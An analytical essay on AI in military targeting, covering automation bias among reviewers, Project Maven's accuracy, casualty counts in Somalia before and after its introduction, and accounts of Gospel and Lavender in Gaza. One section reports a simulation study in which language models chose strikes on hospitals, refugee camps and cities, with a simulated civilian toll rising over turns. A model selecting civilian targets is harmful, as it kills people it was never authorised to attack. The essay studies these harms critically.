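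Whether people could check the answer for themselves probably mattered most. In the easier aircraft rounds the evidence was in the picture, but in Holbrook's task it was no longer available. The cadets could do well in less time than the 20 seconds reported for some reviews in Gaza because they didn't need to look anywhere else. An analyst checking whether an object labelled a tank is really a tractor is in a similar position. An analyst who sees only that a man has a score of seven is closer to Holbrook's participants. I would expect the higher rates of deference in that case, although neither experiment tested such a score.

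Better software does not solve the problem by itself, because users stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Less checking need not harm civilians overall. If software makes 10 mistakes in 100 and a reviewer catches half, 5 get through. If a better version makes 2 and the reviewer has stopped checking, only 2 get through. The danger is that the army will use the better version somewhere unfamiliar, where it makes 40 mistakes in 100. A reviewer who still caught half would let 20 through, while one who had stopped checking would let through all 40.

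Operators can also harm civilians by rejecting correct information from a machine, so teaching officers to distrust it is not a solution. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement. Operators therefore need to know when to trust the software. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that the most effective designs make users verify the software's advice independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

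### How well Maven recognises objects

Outsiders find it hard to establish how accurate an army's software is. According to the most widely quoted figures, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times repeated these figures during the 2026 Iran war, but they come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Image recognition has improved since then, so they may well understate what the software can do now.

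Earlier figures vary widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80% for people, vehicles and buildings a week after the first combat trials began in late 2017. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the book *Project Maven* by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, writes that the early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. Both could be true. If a video shows 100 vehicles, and the software finds 80 of them but also labels 90 rocks as vehicles, it has found 80% of the vehicles, but 53% of its detections are wrong. The share of wrong detections matters more to people near the objects that the software mislabels.

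Terrain made a large difference. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out against green jungle instead of dusty ground. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores fell to between 10% and 30% in Ukraine in 2022. The software could not recognise objects in snow or distinguish a working tank from one that had lost its turret. The scores began to recover after the Americans collected new images and the companies retrained their models, but this took time. Software is therefore likely to perform worst in the opening days of a war in a new place, when an army may also want to strike hundreds of targets a day.

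*Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed. At that rate, a search of 1,000 square kilometres would yield 10,000 errors. If each took 72 seconds, the pace the Army is aiming for, a cell of 20 people would need ten hours just to dismiss them. Analysts can dismiss many at a glance, and other intelligence will rule out more, but this work leaves less time to examine the plausible ones.

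Targeting software can also overstate its own reliability. Military Times reports that an experimental US Air Force targeting system was about 25% accurate in real conditions in 2021 but rated its confidence at 90%. The general who disclosed this blamed unsuitable training data. The West Point cadets gave more weight to advice marked as confident, and an operator who did the same would have trusted this system when it was wrong.

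Software can search far more ground than any analyst, so a direct comparison of the two misses much of what the software is for. In Somalia, operators soon stopped using the first version because its labels flickered on and off. Later, during a live operation, the software picked out a person hiding in bushes whom no human had seen, as Manson recounts to Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. *Point, click, destroy* describes a case more relevant to civilians, in which American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice the shepherd, whom Maven detected in less than one second on the same video. Both examples are successes that the people who built the system had reason to remember, but they make the protective tools proposed by CNA more plausible.

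More recent official statements mostly concern speed. In May 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversees part of Maven, said that the delay between an object's appearance and its detection had fallen by 80% (Defense One, 2025). He also described an exercise in which one targeting cell cut its time from hours to minutes (Breaking Defense, 2025). The agency has begun to accredit models against formal criteria for accuracy and reliability, and MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* mentions two that have passed, one of them in Maven. Accreditation is a safeguard if the criteria are strict, but an outsider would still need to know the error rate and the terrain in which the agency measured it.

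The Americans have been collecting images of Chinese ships since 2023, but Manson told The Wire China that accuracy at sea is still lower than anyone would want. A drop of spray on a boat's only camera can interrupt tracking. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, she adds that automatic target recognition has not succeeded on the drones developed for a war with China. Officials have argued to her that they could accept more mistakes at sea than in a city, because a miss would hit water instead of civilians. That argument makes sense if there are no fishing boats in the area.

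### Language models choose targets

Language models have begun to play a part in deciding what to attack, which is a broader task than recognising a tank. Military Times reports that Maven used Anthropic's model Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested how three general-purpose models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1) choose targets when they run a simulated war.

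In each run, one model played all six countries in an air conflict. Drinkall left the countries unnamed but set the conflict in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Over 14 turns, each country chose three actions per turn from a list of 30 that ranged from diplomacy to bombing. Five of the actions were strikes on military targets. Five were strikes on "dual-use" targets, such as a bridge or a power station, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Another five were strikes on a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. Each model completed 30 runs, ten per region.

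Drinkall's Civilian Target Rate is the average number of strikes on purely civilian targets per run:

CTR = (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_R) / R

where R is the number of runs and C₁, C₂ and so on are the civilian strikes in each run. To measure tolerance for civilian deaths, Drinkall gave every dual-use and civilian target a simulated death toll based on three past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city, and averaged it over the strikes that the model chose.

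| Model | Runs with any civilian strike | Civilian Target Rate (95% interval) | Dual-use strikes per run | Simulated deaths per dual-use or civilian strike, turns 1–4 | The same, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) | 17.4 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | 16.8 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) | 14.8 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

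The six countries together made 252 choices per run. Random choices would have struck civilian targets an average of 42 times per run, and by that standard all three models mostly avoided them. Gemini still chose a civilian target about once in 280 actions and LLaMA about once in 73, whereas a planner who followed the law would never deliberately bomb a refugee camp. A human reviewer should catch a proposed strike on a target labelled "hospital" much more easily than one on a hospital that the software has labelled "barracks".

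The rise in the simulated toll over time is harder to guard against. Across all models, the average went from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. If a staff works with a model for days, each proposal may seem to go only slightly further than the last, and none need be obviously unlawful.

Drinkall argues that choosing a model amounts to choosing a level of legal and moral risk. The data support this for LLaMA and Gemini, whose Civilian Target Rates differ by more than chance would explain. GPT-4o's rate is not statistically distinguishable from either. Region made no significant difference to civilian strikes but did affect some dual-use strikes. Gemini chose 82% more of these in the Middle East than in the South China Sea. With ten runs per region, the test could easily have missed smaller effects. Because the countries were unnamed, the test provides little evidence on whether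 a model would treat one nationality's civilians as more expendable than another's.

Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack. Drinkall had no human players for comparison, and officers given the same list might also have made choices that look bad in the results. The three models date from 2024 and 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. Greater capability could make a model better at applying the law or better at justifying a strike, so the old rates are a poor guide to how newer models would behave. Claude was not tested. An army could easily repeat the test on each new model before giving the model to planners.

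Drinkall contrasts this approach with a 2025 study by Mavi and colleagues, who gave models openly unlawful targeting orders and measured how often they refused. A model could refuse such orders and still do badly in Drinkall's test, where nobody ordered the strikes on civilians.

### What a laboratory leaves out

These experiments tested people with invented advice, and software without the people who would review it, but what happens to civilians depends on how the two work together. In a hypothetical set of 100 civilian lorries, suppose that analysts alone would correctly identify 84 and the software alone 60, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Analysts who defer to the software in a tenth of the cases where it wrongly disagrees with them, and in half of the cases where it rightly does, would identify about 85, slightly more than they would alone. Analysts who defer in two-thirds of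 all disagreements would identify only 68. If the software were 90% accurate, even this second group would identify 88.

A short experiment cannot show which group a targeting cell will resemble after a month of war. The cadets made ten judgements in a survey that took about 12 minutes. Kraus recounts from Manson's book that an officer who used Maven in support of Ukraine described rapidly approving its conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." According to GZERO Media (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them, and Manson warns that the ability to cross-check is eroding. Tiredness, fear for their own soldiers and a commander waiting for an answer could make officers check less carefully, though knowing that real people may die could make some of them more careful.

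Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, mistakes will follow even when no individual is biased. The number of people who could object also matters. Manson told Hendrix that people had been involved at six points in the decision cycle she studied in 2023 and 2024, and that with Maven, computers replaced them at three of those points and a person only supervised at another. An experiment on a single reviewer cannot measure the effect of removing the other people.

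Enemies also adapt. The director of a Ukrainian drone company told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because of camouflage. An aircraft in a survey is not disguised, and none of the combatants in Holbrook's pictures had moved into a block of flats.

The experimenters also knew the right answer to every question, so they could identify each mistake. After an air strike, someone has to visit the site or find the families to establish who died.

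## Casualty counts before and after AI was introduced

The US military seldom visits the site of a strike or talks to civilian witnesses. Researchers from the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School reviewed 228 of its investigations into civilian casualties in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. Investigators had inspected the site in 16% of them and interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5%. In Somalia, US Africa Command (AFRICOM) had not interviewed any civilian witnesses by early 2020, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties*. Much of what outsiders know about the dead there comes from casualty recorders, who collect reports of civilian deaths and grade the evidence for each. Airwars, one such recorder, has used its records to compare the years before and after the US military introduced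 AI in Somalia.

### How recorders count the dead

Airwars builds its Somalia database from official statements, local and international news, photographs, videos, social media posts and military documents that journalists obtained under freedom-of-information law. On 2 February 2020, for example, AFRICOM announced that a strike near the town of Jilib had killed one terrorist and no civilians. A Somali journalist tweeted that the strike had killed his brother-in-law's daughter and injured three other relatives. A local radio station named the dead girl as Nurto Kusow, aged 17, and said the wounded included a 15-year-old girl and a 70-year-old woman. Airwars recorded these reports in one entry alongside AFRICOM's denial.

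Each entry then gets a grade. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* defines "confirmed" as harm for which an armed force has accepted responsibility, and "fair" as harm reported by two or more credible sources, with a likely or confirmed attack nearby. A claim from a single source is "weak". In January 2021 two US strikes hit the radio station of al-Shabaab, the armed group that the United States mainly fights in Somalia. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* (2021) grades the report of two wounded civilians as weak, which seems right, since the report came from the station itself.

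Because sources often disagree about how many people died, recorders give a minimum and a maximum. By early 2020 Airwars had found 61 incidents in which US forces had allegedly harmed civilians in Somalia. It counted only the 31 rated "confirmed" or "fair", which gave 71 to 139 deaths. A later edition of the count gives 91 to 167 deaths from 37 incidents, while including all 99 alleged incidents would give 244 to 407. The minimum is cautious, but it can still be too high or too low, because two credible sources may repeat the same false rumour and journalists may never hear of a death in a village that al-Shabaab controls. General Stephen Townsend, who later headed AFRICOM, wrote in 2017 that Airwars' claims were often unsupported by fact.

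AFRICOM had admitted only two civilian deaths by early 2020. Part of the gap comes from how it looks for evidence. It told The Intercept that it could not reach al-Shabaab strongholds and had other ways to assess claims. It also counts men differently. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who led US special operations in Africa, said that all men of military age counted as legitimate targets if they were with suspected al-Shabaab members in places the United States classed as supporting the group. The two deaths AFRICOM admitted were of a woman and a child, whom it had at first counted among five "terrorists" killed in one strike. Local sources say two of the men killed in that strike were also civilians.

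The standard of proof lowers the official count further. AFRICOM confirms that it carried out strikes near Jamaame, in southern Somalia, on 14 and 15 November 2025. It decided that reports of 10 to 12 civilian deaths there did not meet its standard, a preponderance of evidence, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*. Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟* reports that the Guardian used witnesses, photographs and X-rays to document 12 deaths, including those of eight children. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency also recorded 12 deaths around Jamaame over the following days, but its data combine air strikes with ground fighting. Such doubts are reasonable in a single case, but over many cases they make the official total too low. If an investigator thinks that each of ten incidents is 40% likely to have been caused by the army, the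 army probably caused about four of them, but the official count is zero because no single incident is more likely than not to be its responsibility.

The gap between official and independent counts varies from war to war. In Iraq and Syria, the US-led coalition accepted 1,417 civilian deaths, while Airwars estimates at least 8,300. The figures for the 2025 campaign in Yemen are much closer. The Pentagon acknowledges 153 deaths and was still assessing 15 other incidents there, while Airwars reported at least 258 deaths, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*. The Yemeni group Mwatana for Human Rights, whose researchers visited sites and interviewed 59 people, estimates 208, according to Common Dreams' *Report Details 500+ Yemeni Civilian Casualties From 2023-25 US Airstrikes*. A comparison over time therefore has to use one recorder's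 figures throughout, because a difference in counting methods may otherwise be mistaken for a change in civilian deaths.

### Somalia before and after Maven

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation that Airwars published jointly with The Intercept in November 2026, meets this condition. It compares the two years before Project Maven's image recognition software reached Baledogle, a base for US special forces in Somalia, with the two years after. Katrina Manson's book dates the software's arrival to December 2017. The table gives the investigation's figures as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), with deaths per strike calculated from the first two rows.

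| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths is associated with the rise in strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 civilians killed per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 come from a higher average toll per strike, which rose because a larger share of strikes harmed civilians. The strikes that did so were no deadlier than before, at between two and three deaths each in both periods.

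That larger share could easily be due to chance. The fractions are roughly 9 of 64 strikes and 32 of 153. A difference this large would occur about one time in four even if the risk per strike had stayed the same. The rise in total deaths is much harder to attribute to chance, but it mainly reflects a decision to strike more often.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a narrower conclusion than the headline in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, might suggest. Shabibi names other causes for the rise in deaths and writes that it is "nigh impossible" to establish the role of AI in enough cases to draw significant conclusions, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

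### What else changed in Somalia

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. The declaration removed Obama's requirement that commanders be nearly certain a strike would not harm civilians. For most of Obama's presidency, suspected members of al-Shabaab had also been lawful targets only if they threatened the United States. After the declaration, AFRICOM could kill anyone it judged to be a member, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*. The power to approve strikes moved from the White House down the chain of command, according to *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026). Bolduc told The Intercept that AFRICOM then carried out strikes it would not have carried out before. Each of these changes could raise both the number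 of strikes and the share that harm civilians, whether or not AFRICOM used Maven.

The timing suggests that the new rules mattered more than the software, at least at first. US forces carried out 14 strikes in 2016, a little over one a month. Amnesty International counted 34 in 2017 after the declaration, or nearly four a month, almost all before Maven could have had any effect. The rate was still just under four a month in 2018, Maven's first full year, when there were 47 strikes. The number rose to 63 in 2019. Better software may have contributed to that increase, but this can't be determined from the strike count.

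Airwars' "before" period therefore contains about 16 months under the old rules and eight under the new ones. A fairer test would compare those eight months with 2018, when the rules were probably much the same. Airwars could make this comparison because it has a date for every strike, but with only about 30 strikes in one of the periods, only a very large effect would be detectable.

Dividing the data at a different point can reverse the trend in deaths per strike. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* splits Airwars' data by presidency. It reports 67 strikes and ground operations under Bush and Obama, with at least 59 alleged civilian deaths, and 276 under Trump, with at least 134. Deaths per operation therefore fell from 0.88 to 0.49. These figures include ground raids, cover more years and probably include weaker claims, so they do not refute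 Shabibi's. But deaths per strike is weak evidence if the trend depends on where the data is divided.

In later years, too, the number of strikes followed the president and the state of the war much more closely than the adoption of Maven. US forces made only 48 strikes in Somalia during Biden's four years in office, while Maven was spreading through the US military, and 132 in 2025 alone, after Trump returned, according to Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026). The addition of a new type of target had less effect on the number of strikes. The United States first struck the Somali branch of Islamic State in November 2017, a month before Maven arrived, but hit it only 15 times in the next seven years, compared with at least 213 strikes on al-Shabaab.

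Recording improved as well. Airwars took over and refined the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's database, and its count of acknowledged US attacks was 40% higher. In 2019 Amnesty published an investigation of five strikes that had killed 14 people. The Intercept (2019) reported the findings, and AFRICOM rejected them. In 2019, investigators could still find witnesses to a strike from 2018, but many traces of a strike from early 2016 had probably gone. Some of the rise in recorded deaths may therefore come from better recording.

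The most serious gap is that nobody outside the military knows how many of the 153 strikes involved Maven. Operators in Somalia soon gave up on the flickering first version, so the software may have gone unused for part of the "after" period. If Maven played a part in one strike in ten and doubled the average deaths in those strikes from 0.39 to 0.78, it would have caused about six of the 79 deaths. That is far too few to notice in the total, and a large reduction in deaths per strike would be equally hard to see.

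### What the counts can support

Recorded civilian deaths did rise after AI arrived. Better recording may explain a part of the increase, but hardly a tripling.

Neither total deaths nor deaths per strike fell after AI was introduced, so the Somali figures cannot be cited as proof that Maven protects civilians. They also don't support a Palantir spokesperson's statement to Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Maven may still have saved lives, but the counts can't show this without an estimate of how many people would have died under the looser rules alone. If that number was 100, the software saved 21 people. If it was 60, the software led to 19 more deaths.

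These figures therefore don't support the claim that AI caused the additional deaths, though it may still be true. Shabibi points out that software built to find more targets faster would be expected to increase the number of strikes. But looser rules would also explain the increase, and they fit its timing better. Evidence about single strikes, such as the one at Barisha in Syria in 2019, can link the software to particular deaths, but it can't establish the rate of such deaths.

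### The pace in Yemen and Iran

The pace of US strikes changed far more with the war in Iran than it had in Somalia. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Yemen between mid-March and May 2025, according to Washington Post reporting relayed by Alsumaria's *واشنطن بوست* (2026). They struck about as many on the first day of the war in Iran.

US forces in the region were using AI to find targets by February 2024, before either campaign, so the presence of AI does not explain the difference. Iran is a larger country with many more military sites, and the United States had larger aims there. A newer version of Maven may have let staff process more targets, but these figures do not show how many more.

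If US strikes in Iran had killed as many civilians per target as in Yemen, the 13,000 targets struck in 38 days would mean about 2,000 deaths based on the Pentagon's count for Yemen, or 3,400 based on Airwars'. This projection is fragile because an average from one campaign is a poor predictor of the next when a few strikes cause most of the deaths. Two strikes, on the port of Ras Isa and on a migrant detention centre in Saada, account for 148 of the 153 deaths that the Pentagon acknowledges in Yemen. Without them, the same calculation using the Pentagon's count would give about 65 deaths in Iran, fewer than half the number who died at the school in Minab.

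### Children, homes and the hours before dawn

Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an analysis, supported by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism (ARIJ), of 884 air operations by the United States and its coalition partners in those four countries from 2007 to May 2025. The journalists used Airwars' data, left out incidents that were disputed or impossible to classify, and took the lowest estimate for each of the rest. They found that the operations killed or wounded at least 3,336 civilians: 1,336 in Syria, 991 in Yemen, 793 in Iraq and 216 in Somalia. The real toll must be much higher, because Airwars estimates at least 8,300 deaths in the war in Iraq and Syria alone.

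Children make up 1,286 of the casualties, or 39%. Axadle gives the share as 42%, which does not match its own totals and may leave out victims of unknown age. Night attacks account for the largest share of civilian casualties. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official responsible for civilian protection, said that air strikes often support ground raids overnight or around dawn, when a wanted man is easier to find because he is at home with his children.

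Protective software that counts pedestrians would rate an attack at four in the morning as safe if the street were empty, even though the houses are full. Alerts like those reported for "Where's Daddy?" would direct operators to the time when a targeted man's family is most exposed.

These figures don't isolate the effect of AI, because much of the period predates Maven and the analysis does not separate strikes that used software from those that didn't. The analysis also found that 2.3 civilians were killed for every combatant in the first months of Trump's second term, the highest ratio under any president it covered. Since the data come from an organisation that looks for civilian harm, strikes that hurt no civilians are probably under-represented, so the ratio should not be applied to all US strikes. The analysis does establish a pattern that existed before AI and that software trained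 or tuned on past operations could continue.

### The records a fair comparison would need

Marcus argues in *Is AI already killing people by accident?* that nobody will really know whether AI helps or hurts until the military itself studies the harm to civilians. Such a study would need to record what the software did in each strike, because first detecting a target, ranking it against others and merely displaying it on a map could have quite different effects. It would also need to record the type of target, the weapon, the time of day, the number of people living nearby, the rules in force and the rank of the person who approved the attack. Investigators would have to establish the outcome of every strike in the same way, preferably with site visits or interviews, and without knowing whether AI was involved.

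With such records, analysts could separate the software from the rules by comparing units that received it with units that had not yet done so. The estimated effect per strike is

E = (a₁ − a₀) − (b₁ − b₀)

where a₀ and a₁ are civilian deaths per strike before and after the software arrived in the units that received it, and b₀ and b₁ are the figures for the other units over the same months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army loosens its rules just as the software arrives. Deaths per strike rise from 0.4 to 0.5 in the units with the software and from 0.4 to 0.6 in the units without it. E is then −0.1, so the software saved one life in every ten strikes, although a simple before-and-after comparison would have blamed it for a rise. The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed alike. It fails if the army gives new software first to the units with the most dangerous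 missions.

E would also miss deaths from additional strikes. Analysts would need each unit's total number of strikes and, ideally, the targets it considered and rejected.

The study would need about 600 strikes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 14% to 20% in the share of strikes that harm civilians, compared with the 64 and 153 in Somalia. The Iran war alone would provide enough strikes, if the records exist. The military does compile detailed files on some strikes. In 2023 The Intercept published one on the attack that killed the woman and child in Somalia, the first such file from a drone strike in Africa to become public, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023). But a US spokesperson told Airwars (2026) that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in particular strikes. If so, it would have to start recording its use of AI before anyone could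 do the study.

AFRICOM's announcements no longer always name the area of a strike or estimate casualties, Long War Journal reports. Recorders will find it harder to match a local report of a death with a known attack, and more claims will remain rated "weak" because they lack a second source. A fall in Airwars' count for these years could mean that fewer civilians died, or only that AFRICOM published less.

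## Insiders' accounts of AI targeting in Gaza

Israeli officers who worked with the targeting software used in Gaza have described it to journalists, so outsiders know more about AI targeting there than in Somalia, where nobody outside the military knows which strikes used AI. Most of the officers spoke anonymously because describing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny much of what they said.

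Most of the detail comes from two investigations that +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, published with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) deals mainly with buildings and draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. *‘Lavender’* (2024) deals with people, and its sources are six officers who had served in the war.

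### How Gospel kept up the supply of buildings

Gospel's recommended targets included the homes of suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. A former intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that a person reviewed each target before an attack but did not need to spend much time on it. A source from the army's targeting division said staff worked through a checklist and felt their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. Aviv Kochavi, who headed the army until 2023, said publicly that it once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system generated 100 a day during the 11-day war of 2021.

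Intelligence sources said that in earlier campaigns the air force had run out of targets of military value, after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the IDF reported striking 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day, roughly four times the pace of 2014.

The software could have supplied targets faster without making mistakes. In the first five days of the war, the IDF classed 1,329 of its 2,687 targets as "power targets", meaning high-rises and public buildings. Three sources with experience of such strikes said the army hoped that destroying these buildings would make civilians put pressure on Hamas. The air force's chief of staff said every attack had a legitimate military target. A former intelligence official said one could find something connected with Hamas in any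 building in Gaza. If so, software could correctly identify such a connection, and the families on the other floors would still lose their homes.

### How Lavender scored people, and who checked the scores

Lavender gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 based on how closely their data resembled that of known militants. A source who had worked with the team that trained it told +972 Magazine that the training examples of "Hamas operatives" included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. Software trained on these examples would tend to flag other civilians who communicate in similar ways. In *"Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system"* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak about their study of Lavender, Rehak describes the system's method as positive-unlabelled learning. Such software learns from known cases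 and from many people whose status is unknown. An army would find it hard to measure how often the software wrongly flags civilians without a group of confirmed civilians to test it on.

Officers set the minimum score that made someone a target. According to B., a senior officer, the list peaked at 37,000 names but kept changing with the definition of an operative. On days when the army ran short of targets, it attacked people with lower scores. When the army used a broad definition, police officers and civil defence staff appeared on the list.

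About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred names by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the evidence behind each name. B. spent about 20 seconds on each person, confirming that the target was a man, often from his voice. This check could not catch what B. called the most common mistake, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger.

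Some of the officers defended the system. One said a junior militant did not justify the hours of checking that a senior commander would. B. trusted the statistics more than the judgement of a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, because the alternative to Lavender in October 2023 was the judgement of angry and grieving people, who also make mistakes.

### What a 10% error rate would mean

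A 10 percent error rate on a list of 37,000 people would mean 3,700 errors, and a legal study summarised by Altiorem concludes that several thousand people may have been misclassified. If the sample contained 300 names, sampling error alone would put the figure anywhere between about 2,400 and 5,000. It is also uncertain whether the 10 percent rate applied to the list at its longest. Names that an army adds by lowering the threshold are likely to be wrong more often than those already on the list.

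The size of the list also casts doubt on what the check measured. At 90% accuracy, 33,300 of the names would be correct, but American and Israeli estimates put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 before the war, according to The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024). Fighters from Islamic Jihad could account for the difference, but only if Lavender had found nearly everyone in both groups. It seems more likely that "affiliated with Hamas" included people who were not fighters. A policeman on the Hamas payroll may have counted as a correct result, in which case the share of civilians on the list was above 10%.

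These figures are not death tolls, because the army did not attack everyone on the list, and those it did attack often had their families with them. If it attacked 5% of 3,700 wrongly listed men and killed four people each time, those errors led to 740 deaths. If it attacked 30% and killed six people each time, they led to 6,660. No public source gives the percentage attacked or the average number of people killed in each attack.

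### Homes at night, and the number of deaths allowed

The six officers told +972 Magazine that the army usually attacked listed men at home, often at night, because its surveillance could easily link each resident to a house and tracking programs such as "Where's Daddy?" showed when a man was home. One officer added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative when the number of attacks fell.

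Two sources said that officers were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a junior militant in the first weeks of the war. B. recalled that the limit dropped to five after a week, which made it very difficult to attack men who had families at home, and later rose again. The limit could exceed 100 for the most senior commanders. Peter Gersten, an American general who served in the campaign against Islamic State, said that the US limit was typically zero for a low-level commander and would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden. Three of the Israeli officers said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior militants, to save the expensive guided ones.

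The accounts are not entirely consistent. The army reportedly stopped requiring proper checks about two weeks into the war, but another officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two. A third source said the full list entered the tracking systems some weeks later. If E. is right, the 20-second checks may have led to far fewer attacks than the 37,000 figure suggests.

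### The military's reply

In April 2024 the IDF told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and not a list of operatives eligible for attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It said most of its munitions were precision-guided and its pilots could release unguided bombs accurately. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

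The fullest official account is *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, which the IDF (2024) last updated in October 2026. In this account, Gospel suggests buildings or other objects that an analyst might look into, and Lavender organises what the army already knows about members of armed groups. The analyst must examine the evidence independently, and neither tool can be the sole basis for identifying a target. An authorised intelligence officer then approves the target, and an operational commander considers legal and humanitarian factors before deciding whether to strike. Each strike requires its own proportionality assessment. The IDF argues that the tools make analysts better informed and reduce mistakes.

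The military's account of what its directives require and the officers' accounts of what their units did could both be accurate if units ignored the directives or received permission to depart from them.

The IDF says that Lavender is only a database, but UPI (2024) points out that Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas, which makes a database of suspected members in effect a list of potential targets. The IDF's denial that software predicts who is a terrorist is also hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture, a recording of which +972 Magazine obtained. In the lecture, the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that his staff ranked the results and set the threshold, though he also insisted that people made the final decisions. Opinio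 Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

### Hasty reviews or permissive rules

In a footnote, *What is Human in Judgment?*, the study of West Point cadets, calls the early reports of reviews lasting seconds, such as the 20-second reviews, "likely incorrect" and attributes the way the army used Lavender to the confidence levels and rules that commanders had set. It cites a December 2024 Washington Post investigation.

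That investigation, which the NZ Herald republished, supports only part of the footnote. It reports that vetting a recommendation took between three minutes and five hours, far longer than 20 seconds. But it also reports that commanders cut the human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. In some cases, poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any corroboration, and at certain times the only check was that the target was male. The New York Times found similar variation in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), which draws on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Some said they confirmed a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three said that in their units, a listing in Lavender was enough. The IDF told the newspaper that superiors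 would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

The most likely explanation is that practice differed between units. The footnote is more convincing on the importance of the rules, but the officers' accounts agree with it there, because they say that the army authorised the short check. The length of the list also limited the time available for each name. A hypothetical team of 100 analysts could check 37,000 names in about two hours at 20 seconds each, but would need about 230 eight-hour days at five hours each. Using the whole list within weeks would therefore have ruled out careful reviews.

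A commander's final decision may not have been much of a safeguard either. Former officials told the Post that senior commanders could not see whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or human sources. An internal audit had found that some of the language software misinterpreted Arabic slang. For example, Hamas members used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish the two meanings.

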